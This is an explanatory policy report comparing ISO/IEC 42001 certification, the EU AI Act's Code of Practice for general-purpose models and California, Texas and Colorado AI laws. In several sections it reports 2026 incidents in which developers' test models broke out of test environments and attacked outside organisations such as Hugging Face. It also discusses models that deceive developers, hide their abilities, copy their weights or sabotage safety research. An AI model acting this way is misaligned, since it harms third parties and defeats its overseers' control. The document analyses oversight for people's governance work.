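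The exact scope of Anthropic's certificate is harder to establish. The announcement refers only to "our AI management system" and lists no products. On a help page, Anthropic includes the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the programming interface that other companies build on. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, write that Anthropic's and OpenAI's certificates both cover model development as well as products. Anthropic's most likely covers the development of Claude and the commercial services built on it. These descriptions do not specify whether it also covers unreleased research models or the environments in which Anthropic tests them. The binding wording is on the certificate, which Anthropic makes available through its online Trust Center.

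Other companies are more specific about what their certification covers. AWS names four services, and Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* names one family of models. Microsoft has a certificate for two of its AI products, and Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues* covers a third. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* has the broadest description.

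| Company | What the certificate covers | Published audit result |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | No findings at the first surveillance audit, November 2025 |
| IBM | The management system for the Granite language models | No non-conformities, or no major ones |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business products and models, as producer and provider | None on its security page |
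| Google | Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app | None on its certification page |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models, Security Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot | No non-conformities for Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026 |

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates differ so much in scope that saying a company is certified means little without stating what the certificate covers. Amazon Bedrock, for example, gives customers access to models from several developers. The certificate concerns how AWS manages the service, and AWS warns customers that they do not become certified by association.

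IBM's two accounts of its audit also differ. In the announcement, Gauthier and Leist report "zero non-conformities" after a process that took less than three months. In *IBM's Open Source AI Security Baseline Framework*, Le Hors and Leist report no major non-conformities, which would be true even if the auditors had found minor ones.

### What a certificate shows

A current certificate from an accredited body is reasonable evidence that, within the certificate's scope, a company has assigned responsibility for AI risk, assesses that risk, keeps records and corrects its mistakes. It isn't evidence that the company's model is safe, because the standard sets no limit on what a model may do. The company sets its own plans, and ISO/IEC defines effectiveness as the extent to which it carries out the planned activities and achieves the planned results.

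Suppose a developer's testers get usable instructions for a nerve agent from its model in three attempts out of ten, and the company's written criterion allows up to four. The head of safety reads the report, management reviews the decision, and the company releases the model with every record in order. An auditor would probably be alarmed, and could ask whether the impact assessment considered the people who might die. But if the company had considered them, documented its reasoning and accepted the risk, the auditor could not point to any limit in the standard that the release exceeded. The law might stop the release, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to determine which outside requirements are relevant to them, but a certification audit does not determine whether the company has obeyed the law.

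Independent authors read the standard in much the same way. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that it leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, points out that the standard has no list of technical failure types and no way to quantify an individual system's risk. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which concerns AI that controls physical machines, argues that an audit under the standard does not certify such a system as safe or secure. It adds a separate technical diagnosis without changing the auditor's verdict, and tries this out on an incident involving a Cruise robotaxi. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that a certificate doesn't establish compliance with the EU AI Act either. European bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 in 2026, according to the ISO/IEC catalogue entry, but they are writing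 separate standards for the Act.

Companies sometimes claim more than certification establishes. Google (2024) told customers that its certificate "certifies that Gemini has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". Auditors who sampled Google's processes could support part of that statement, depending on what "responsibly" means, but a reader could easily take it as an assessment of Gemini itself. CEPA, by contrast, notes that the certificates don't guarantee that ChatGPT is accurate, that nobody can misuse Claude, or that Gemini is free from bias.

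Bodkin and colleagues argue that the standard has another gap: Clause 7 has a requirement on competence, but the standard doesn't address whether staff understand the work. This gap has grown since the first certificates. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development as of August 2026. A company could record a human approval for every one of those changes even if the approver understood very little.

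Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which an independent auditor picks a piece of research or engineering and the people responsible explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work that depends on it stops until they can. The audit would test whether those people understand the work, which a signature doesn't do, but Bodkin and colleagues have no trial showing that it makes models safer.

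### Do sound processes make safer products?

Defenders of the standard can accept nearly all of this and still argue that safe products require sound processes. A developer that doesn't record which version of a model it tested can't know whether the version it released is the safe one. If nobody has the authority to stop a release, a worrying test result may change nothing. A numerical limit would also be of little use in a company that measures carelessly or ignores its measurements. And the standard at least requires a reckless company to write down the risks it accepts, which creates a record that employees, courts and regulators can use later.

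This is a good argument for having a management system, but a weaker one for relying on the certificate. A company can have sound processes without being certified, and a certified company's processes can be sound only on paper or only within a narrow scope.

There is very little direct evidence for AI. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications of language models, calls the evidence on adoption thin because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. *CORTEX* cites two early studies, by Mazzinghy and colleagues in logistics and by Ranjbar and colleagues in clinics, that report gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations adopted the standard. These gains mostly benefit the organisation, and customer trust can rise without the product becoming safer. Neither setting resembles a company that trains general-purpose models.

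Older management standards have a longer record. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (David Levine and Michael Toffel, 2010) compared California companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and the survivors' sales and employment grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. The matching doesn't rule out that the adopters had better managers to begin with. Even if adoption caused these differences, they suggest that a management standard improves business performance more than safety, though ISO 9001 was never mainly about safety.

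Process audits can fail badly, as they did at the French firm Poly Implant Prothèse. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, had approved the firm's quality system under EU rules for medical devices. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the firm was filling breast implants with industrial-grade silicone. Its staff had hidden the material before the auditors' visits. The auditors came by appointment to read the records and missed the fraud, which they could have caught by testing implants taken from hospitals. Most companies aren't fraudulent, but the case shows why process audits also need some independent checks on the product.

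The comparison with quality standards may also make ISO/IEC 42001 look more effective than it is. If a certified factory's bolts keep breaking, its customers notice and buy elsewhere, which puts pressure on the company even without an auditor. With a general-purpose model, the customer may be satisfied while someone else is harmed, such as the target of a cyberattack.

Anthropic already held its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when the 2026 incidents occurred in its security tests. The incidents were partly a failure of process, because nobody had checked that the test environments were isolated. A management system is meant to set clear responsibilities between a company and its suppliers, and Annex A of the standard includes an objective on third parties. The incidents therefore support the claim that processes matter, but they also show that a certified company can lack a basic check.

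They don't show that Schellman did a poor audit, since the test environments may have been out of scope. If they were in scope, clause 10 required Anthropic to find the cause and prevent a recurrence, and the next surveillance audit should examine whether it did. The auditors could confirm that Anthropic's partners now carry out the isolation checks it requested, but the standard gives them no basis for deciding whether a model that behaved as Claude did is safe enough to release.

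## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage the risks of those models. The Act states these duties in a few general sentences. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, explains at much greater length how a developer can carry them out. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act.

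### The duties in the AI Act

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models on the EU market, with some exemptions for open ones. According to RGPD's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. They must also supply information to companies that build the model into their own products. This gives downstream developers a legal right to some of the information that the NIST and Berkeley profiles only encourage upstream developers to share, though trade secrets stay protected. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists two more duties: adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content.

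Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Their developers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

A model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent ones. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations used in training as six times the model's parameters times the tokens (word fragments) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴, which is just under the threshold, while 20 trillion tokens would put it over. The developer must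 notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model doesn't belong in the class, as the European Commission's *Article 52* explains.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under Article 55. In a statement published with the chapter in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. The Commission can change the threshold, but the text in force on 27 July 2026 still had the original figure.

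### What signing the Code does

The Code has three chapters. Transparency and Copyright concern Article 53, and Safety and Security concerns Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other methods.

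*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could therefore find that a company had broken the Act even while accepting that it had followed every measure. This seems unlikely in practice unless something had gone badly wrong.

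The Commission lists 21 companies that signed all the chapters relevant to them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms that Article 55 probably doesn't affect. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said in July 2025 that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

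Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis, since Article 55 doesn't mention safety margins or a 20-day search for outside evaluators. But a company that refuses to sign has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate, with less guidance on what the Office will accept. DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list of signatories.

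### Framework, risk identification and analysis

The safety chapter has ten commitments, and the first is to adopt a Safety and Security Framework. In it, a company describes how it will assess its models, which results would trigger stronger safeguards, who is responsible, and whether governments or other outsiders have a say in its decisions. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached. The company gives the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of its approval. The company reviews the framework at least once a year after a release, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable.

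Before each release, the company follows a cycle much like that of ISO 31000. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at fixed points, such as after a set amount of training.

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
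- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

NIST's Generative AI Profile has no entry for loss of control. The Code's signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. However, a risk qualifies only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. A company could reasonably argue that biased hiring advice fails the first condition, because weaker models give it too. The Code is therefore narrower than the Berkeley profile, which includes many harms that depend on how widely people use a model.

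For each risk, the company writes scenarios, gathers outside information, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The rules on testing are among the chapter's most specific. Testers must try to draw out at least as much of the model's capability as the attackers in the scenario could, and must minimise the chance that the model hides its abilities. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests, and a doctorate or three years' work in the field as a sign that a tester is qualified. An auditor can check compliance with these details far more easily than with NIST's request that companies "regularly" test their safeguards.

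The resulting estimate can be much less precise than the tests. A signatory may give a probability distribution or a range of damage in euros, but a label such as "moderate" is also enough.

### The test of acceptable risk

Under Commitment 4, a company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. To decide, it divides each of the four specified risks into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. The company then applies a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that people might bypass.

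Suppose a developer tests its model on simulated break-ins to company networks (the figures are invented). Its framework puts any model that completes at least 30% of them in the "high" tier, which calls for close monitoring of users and restricted access. The model completes 24%. The developer thinks that better tools might raise the score by ten percentage points, so it treats the result as 34% and puts the model in the "high" tier. If those safeguards aren't ready, the developer can't release the model. It must add them or restrict who can use the model, and then assess the risk again.

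This is firmer than the Berkeley profile, where developers need only "consider" a margin of safety, but the Code also lets developers choose the numbers. A competitor could start its "high" tier at 50% and release a model with the same score and ordinary safeguards.

The competitor must justify its choice, including how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office can read the justification. This is an important difference from ISO/IEC 42001, which gives an auditor no limit to cite. The Code has no numerical limit either, but the AI Office can ask whether the company has met its duty under the Act to reduce systemic risk. How much this matters depends on whether the AI Office has the expertise and the will to tell a company that 50% is too high, which it has not yet done publicly.

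### Safeguards and the model report

The chapter lists examples of safety measures, such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users ask, and giving access to a few vetted customers first. Signatories choose among them, but the measures they choose must be able to withstand attempts to defeat them.

The Code requires each company to name the attackers it intends to stop from stealing its models. These must include insiders and an outside group about as capable as ten experienced professionals who have several months, up to €1 million and no existing access. A foreign intelligence service could easily exceed that, so a company that considers itself a target must set a higher security goal. Measures include strong encryption of the model's weights and a check at least every six months of who can access them. A model is exempt from these security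 requirements if a more capable one is already available for download.

The chapter also treats AI models as possible insiders. It calls for sandboxes, mainly to stop a model from copying its own weights to another computer. The models in the 2026 security tests instead used an open connection to attack other organisations, so a developer could have followed a narrow reading of this measure without preventing the attacks.

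The company explains all this to the AI Office in a model report. The report must cover:

- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would change that conclusion
- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation
- the safeguards and their known limits
- how the company decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
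- how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months

The random samples are a useful idea. A developer might report that its model failed 95% of a set of hacking tasks, but the samples might show that the test software crashed before the model could attempt them. Five samples won't reliably reveal a rare fault, but the AI Office can ask for more.

The AI Office doesn't approve models in advance. It receives the report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it already has an interim version and considers the company to be acting in good faith. For a company's most capable models, an update is normally due every six months. Companies publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information.

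### External evaluation and its exceptions

Signatories must evaluate each model themselves and also have qualified outsiders evaluate it. The outside evaluators must be financially and managerially independent of the company, which should rule out a firm that gets most of its income from one developer. They are entitled to access, information and time similar to what the internal team gets.

The evidence for this measure is mostly expert opinion. In the survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62% to 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce systemic risk, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. The survey doesn't show how much harm the audits prevent.

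One of the two exceptions lets a company skip external evaluation if it can't find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty. This exception is reasonable while there are few qualified evaluators, although a company that offers unattractive terms would be more likely to find no one.

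The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed or one released before the Code. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and not create materially different risks. This saves companies from repeating months of work for a slightly cheaper version of an old model. But companies may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and a model that used the exception can apparently serve as the reference for the next. Several small gains could therefore add up before an outsider reviewed the risks again, much as they can under NIST's approach to marginal risk.

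After release, companies must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, with the same exception for similar models. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Stanford HAI had asked NIST for stronger protections of this kind.

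### Incident reports

The deadline for a first report depends on the harm to which the model directly or indirectly led:

| Incident | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | Within 5 days |
| A person's death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Within 15 days |

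A company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that the model was involved. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report with an analysis of the cause within 60 days of the resolution.

The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January 2026 incident in its security tests, so a five-day deadline would have made little difference to when anybody heard of it. The chapter partly addresses this by requiring companies to look for incidents, for example in media reports and user complaints, but its list of monitoring methods mostly concerns models already on the market.

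### How company practice compares with the Code

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages matching the safety measures in the Code's third draft. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This weakens the objection that the drafters invented an entirely new set of burdens. But a matching passage shows only that a company has described something similar, and the study did not judge whether any company complied.

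The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the policies of eight companies with measures in the final Code. Its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) covers limits on risk, and its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) covers release decisions and responsibilities. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had each published a risk framework, although Meta had refused to sign the Code. The institute lists no published framework for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had not signed either.

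The AI Office has better evidence than either group. The European Commission says the office has received information from developers since August 2025 and held technical discussions with them about improving their practices. Those discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many companies had to change their practices.

### Harmonised standards

The Code is meant to be a stopgap. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* records that Article 55 lets companies rely on a code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published". A harmonised standard is written by a European standards body at the Commission's request to support an EU law. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities must assume it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The Code gives no such presumption, so a signatory is in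 a weaker position if the AI Office disagrees with it.

No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are preparing standards for a different part of the Act, the rules on high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. Their draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) described the work as ongoing that December. Even when those standards are ready, they won't give the developer of a language model a presumption of compliance with Article 55.

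A standard for general-purpose models would give companies more certainty, but if one were written now, a company could follow a test method from 2027 for years after it became outdated and still be presumed to comply. The Code recommends reviewing its text about every two years and allowing emergency updates in rare cases. It also ties many of its measures to the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. This wording stays current without revision but is harder to enforce.

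### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for its own tests, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 30% of turnover, for a start-up with a turnover of €50 million.

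The AI Office has few staff for this work. The Next Web reported in the summer that the enforcement unit had 36 staff. The Code's drafters had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit alone, with higher pay to compete for experts. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the AI Office, and on 9 October it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

The Commission's first formal step was to send questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

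Anthropic and OpenAI have received closer attention because of the summer's incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported in October that both had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. As of the latest account, on 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

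### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The investigations may fail at the outset because the incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to Article 3(63), which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose model, and Article 2(8), which puts such work outside the scope of the Act. Lawyers whom Constantin cites conclude that the AI Office has no jurisdiction over the tests. Article 55 doesn't apply to an unreleased model if it isn't legally a general-purpose model.

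People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this view some support, because Article 55 covers systemic risks that may come from developing a model as well as from releasing and using it. The duty to notify the Commission can also begin before release, since it applies once a developer knows that its model will cross the compute threshold. Signatories of the Code have also accepted that they should manage risk during development, although a voluntary code can't extend the Act.

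Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act does cover. This exception probably doesn't help the Commission much, even though it seems to fit these cases. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and the developers had meant their tests to stay inside one.

Whether the research exemption applies may depend on the model. The case for it is strongest for a model like Anthropic's internal research model, which was not a product. The case is weaker for a model that was already on sale when the developer tested it with reduced safeguards, because the exemption covers only work before release. The developer could argue that it tested a separate version that it never sold. The Code's glossary counts versions without safeguards as part of the same model, but the glossary isn't law.

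There are good reasons to exempt research. Developers have to test for dangerous abilities, and a company that risks a fine whenever a test goes wrong might run fewer tests or search its records less thoroughly than Anthropic did. But the exemption would exclude from the Act the period when a developer runs its most capable models with the fewest safeguards, and the organisations those models attacked were not taking part in any research. The European Commission can publish its own interpretation of the Act, which would guide its enforcement, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative one, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

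## American state laws that refer to risk-management standards

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act, and NIST can't make anyone follow its documents. State legislatures have tried two ways of giving such documents some legal effect. California makes large developers disclose how they take account of standards. Texas lets a company cite its compliance with a standard as part of its defence if the state sues it. Colorado passed a law that gave compliance more weight but repealed it before it took effect. The laws have changed quickly, so older summaries are unreliable.

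| Law | Role of standards | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers publish how they approach incorporating standards | In force since January 2026 |
| Texas HB 149 | Substantial compliance is one element of a defence | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | A programme consistent with the AI RMF could show reasonable care | Repealed in May 2026, never in force |
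| Colorado SB 26-189 | Lawmakers dropped the required risk programmes and the defence | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

### Disclosure in California

The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold.

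Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control.

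In the framework, the company describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. The first is incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The others include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and risks from the company's internal use of its models.

The California statute names no particular standard, and its word "approaches" gives developers a lot of discretion. The California Governor's Office (2025) told the public that companies must describe how they have "incorporated" standards, which implies that they must adopt some. But under the statute, a developer that had read the AI RMF and adopted very little of it could probably comply by disclosing that.

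California holds a developer to the text of its own framework. Suppose developer A writes in its framework that it considers NIST's guidance when it plans red-teaming. Developer B writes that an outside team will test every model for two weeks before release and record its level of access, as NIST's misuse draft recommends. Both then release a model after three days of internal testing. A has kept its promise if it considered the guidance, but B has broken the law, and the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. Because a NIST recommendation becomes binding when a developer copies it into its framework, developers have a reason to copy only the vague ones.

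B could have weakened its framework first. It would then have had 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so the public might have learned of the change only after the release.

Developers must also publish a report with each new model, summarising the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A company whose ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only one product might break this rule if it cited the certificate as proof that it manages such risks in all its models.

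The maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the rule covers, while EU fines can reach 3% of turnover. A company that committed many violations would pay more, but bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

### A dispute over one company's framework

The first public accusation that OpenAI had violated the law came within weeks of it taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to get that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

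OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it released with the model. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that the model lacked this autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and found no ambiguity in them.

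To decide this case, a court would have to interpret OpenAI's own document. If California had required a particular standard that defined when the safeguards applied, OpenAI could not have decided that itself on the day of release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law as requiring "basically just" a voluntary plan and honesty about it. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no penalty appears to have followed.

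SB 53 was also of little use after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The law requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but it applies only under several conditions. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake.

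Attorney General Rob Bonta's November suit against OpenAI rests at least partly on much older and more general law. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) names public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. The complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment "without proper oversight". OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. The court may well look at documents such as the NIST and Berkeley profiles to decide what proper oversight would have been, even though no statute requires it to.

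Two states have built on California's model. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with amendments that bring it closer to SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the country's first law to require independent audits of AI developers' safety practices (Dunne, 2026). Auditors will catch broken promises that a developer would prefer not to disclose. But if they check a company only against its own framework, a vague framework will be as easy to comply with as it is in California.

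### What a company sued in Texas would have to show

The governor of Texas signed the state's AI law on 22 June 2025 (IAPP, *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*). The law prohibits a short list of mostly intentional acts, such as building AI to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate against people of a particular race or religion.

Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a defendant isn't liable if it discovers the violation in one of four ways. One is an internal review, which counts only if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework". The legislature didn't name the AI RMF itself, but it would almost certainly qualify as another recognised framework.

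Under the statute's wording, substantial compliance with the AI RMF is a defence only if the company also found the violation through its own review. Lawyers have sometimes described this defence too generously. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA*, for example, lists substantial compliance as enough on its own.

In a hypothetical case, a company sells software that scores apartment rental applicants, and one of its managers has secretly added a rule that lowers the scores of applicants from one religion.

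1. A rejected applicant complains through the attorney general's website. The attorney general can then demand descriptions of the software's data, outputs, known limitations and monitoring.
2. The attorney general sends a notice of violation. The company has 60 days to fix the problem, document the fix and change its policies, and if it does so the state can't sue. Most companies would presumably stop here, so the defence matters mainly when a company misses the deadline or can't undo the violation.
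3. In court, the company shows that it discovered the rule itself. Its evidence is a dated report from a quarterly internal review.
4. The company also shows that it substantially complies with the profile. It produces a list of NIST's 212 suggested actions. It has carried out 90, explains why 70 don't apply to its product, and has skipped 52.

The state's lawyers point out that the skipped actions include independent evaluation. The judge must then decide, without guidance from the legislature, whether 90 actions amount to substantial compliance. If the company loses, it owes $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation it can't cure, or $10,000 to $12,000 for one it could have cured. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day.

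The company would have had an easier case if it had found the rule by testing the software on fictional applicants. Testing, including red-teaming, is another of the Texas law's four ways to discover a violation, and it doesn't require compliance with any framework. Neither does learning of the violation from someone else's feedback or by following a state agency's guidelines. The law therefore gives companies only a modest reason to adopt the NIST profile and a stronger reason to test their products.

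The defence also fits poorly with the acts that Texas prohibits, because those acts depend on intent and a company usually knows its own intentions without having to discover them. It makes most sense when, as in the example, an employee acted without the management's knowledge. The defence does not expressly require the company to have found the violation before the state did, or to have corrected it afterwards, so the courts would have to settle both points.

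### Colorado's repealed defence

Colorado's 2024 law required companies that used AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), they could demonstrate this care with a risk-management programme consistent with the AI RMF. This gave the framework more weight than it has in Texas, because following it would have helped a company show that it had met its main legal duty.

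This provision never took effect, so no court has had to decide what "consistent with the AI RMF" means under the Colorado law. Colorado delayed the law's start from February to June 2026, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Lawmakers removed the duty of care, the annual impact assessments, the risk-management programmes and the affirmative defences (defences that the accused company has to prove), according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Companies instead get 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general notifies them (Byte Back, 2026). The replacement starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

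### Should laws refer to standards?

The main argument for these references is that a standards body can update its guidance without a legislative vote, whereas a legislature can't redefine an adequate safety test every few months. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency for a similar reason: AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. References can also save companies work. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises California for aligning its law with existing standards, which helps keep requirements consistent from place to place.

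The argument from speed depends on somebody updating the standard. The "most recent version" of NIST's profile is still the one from July 2024, which leaves out models that evade their developers' control. The Reason Foundation also concedes that the field lacks agreed standards on dangerous behaviour, and it sees SB 53 as a way to gather the information needed for better rules. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) likewise expect California to learn from what companies disclose, provided the state can check it, but they say the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

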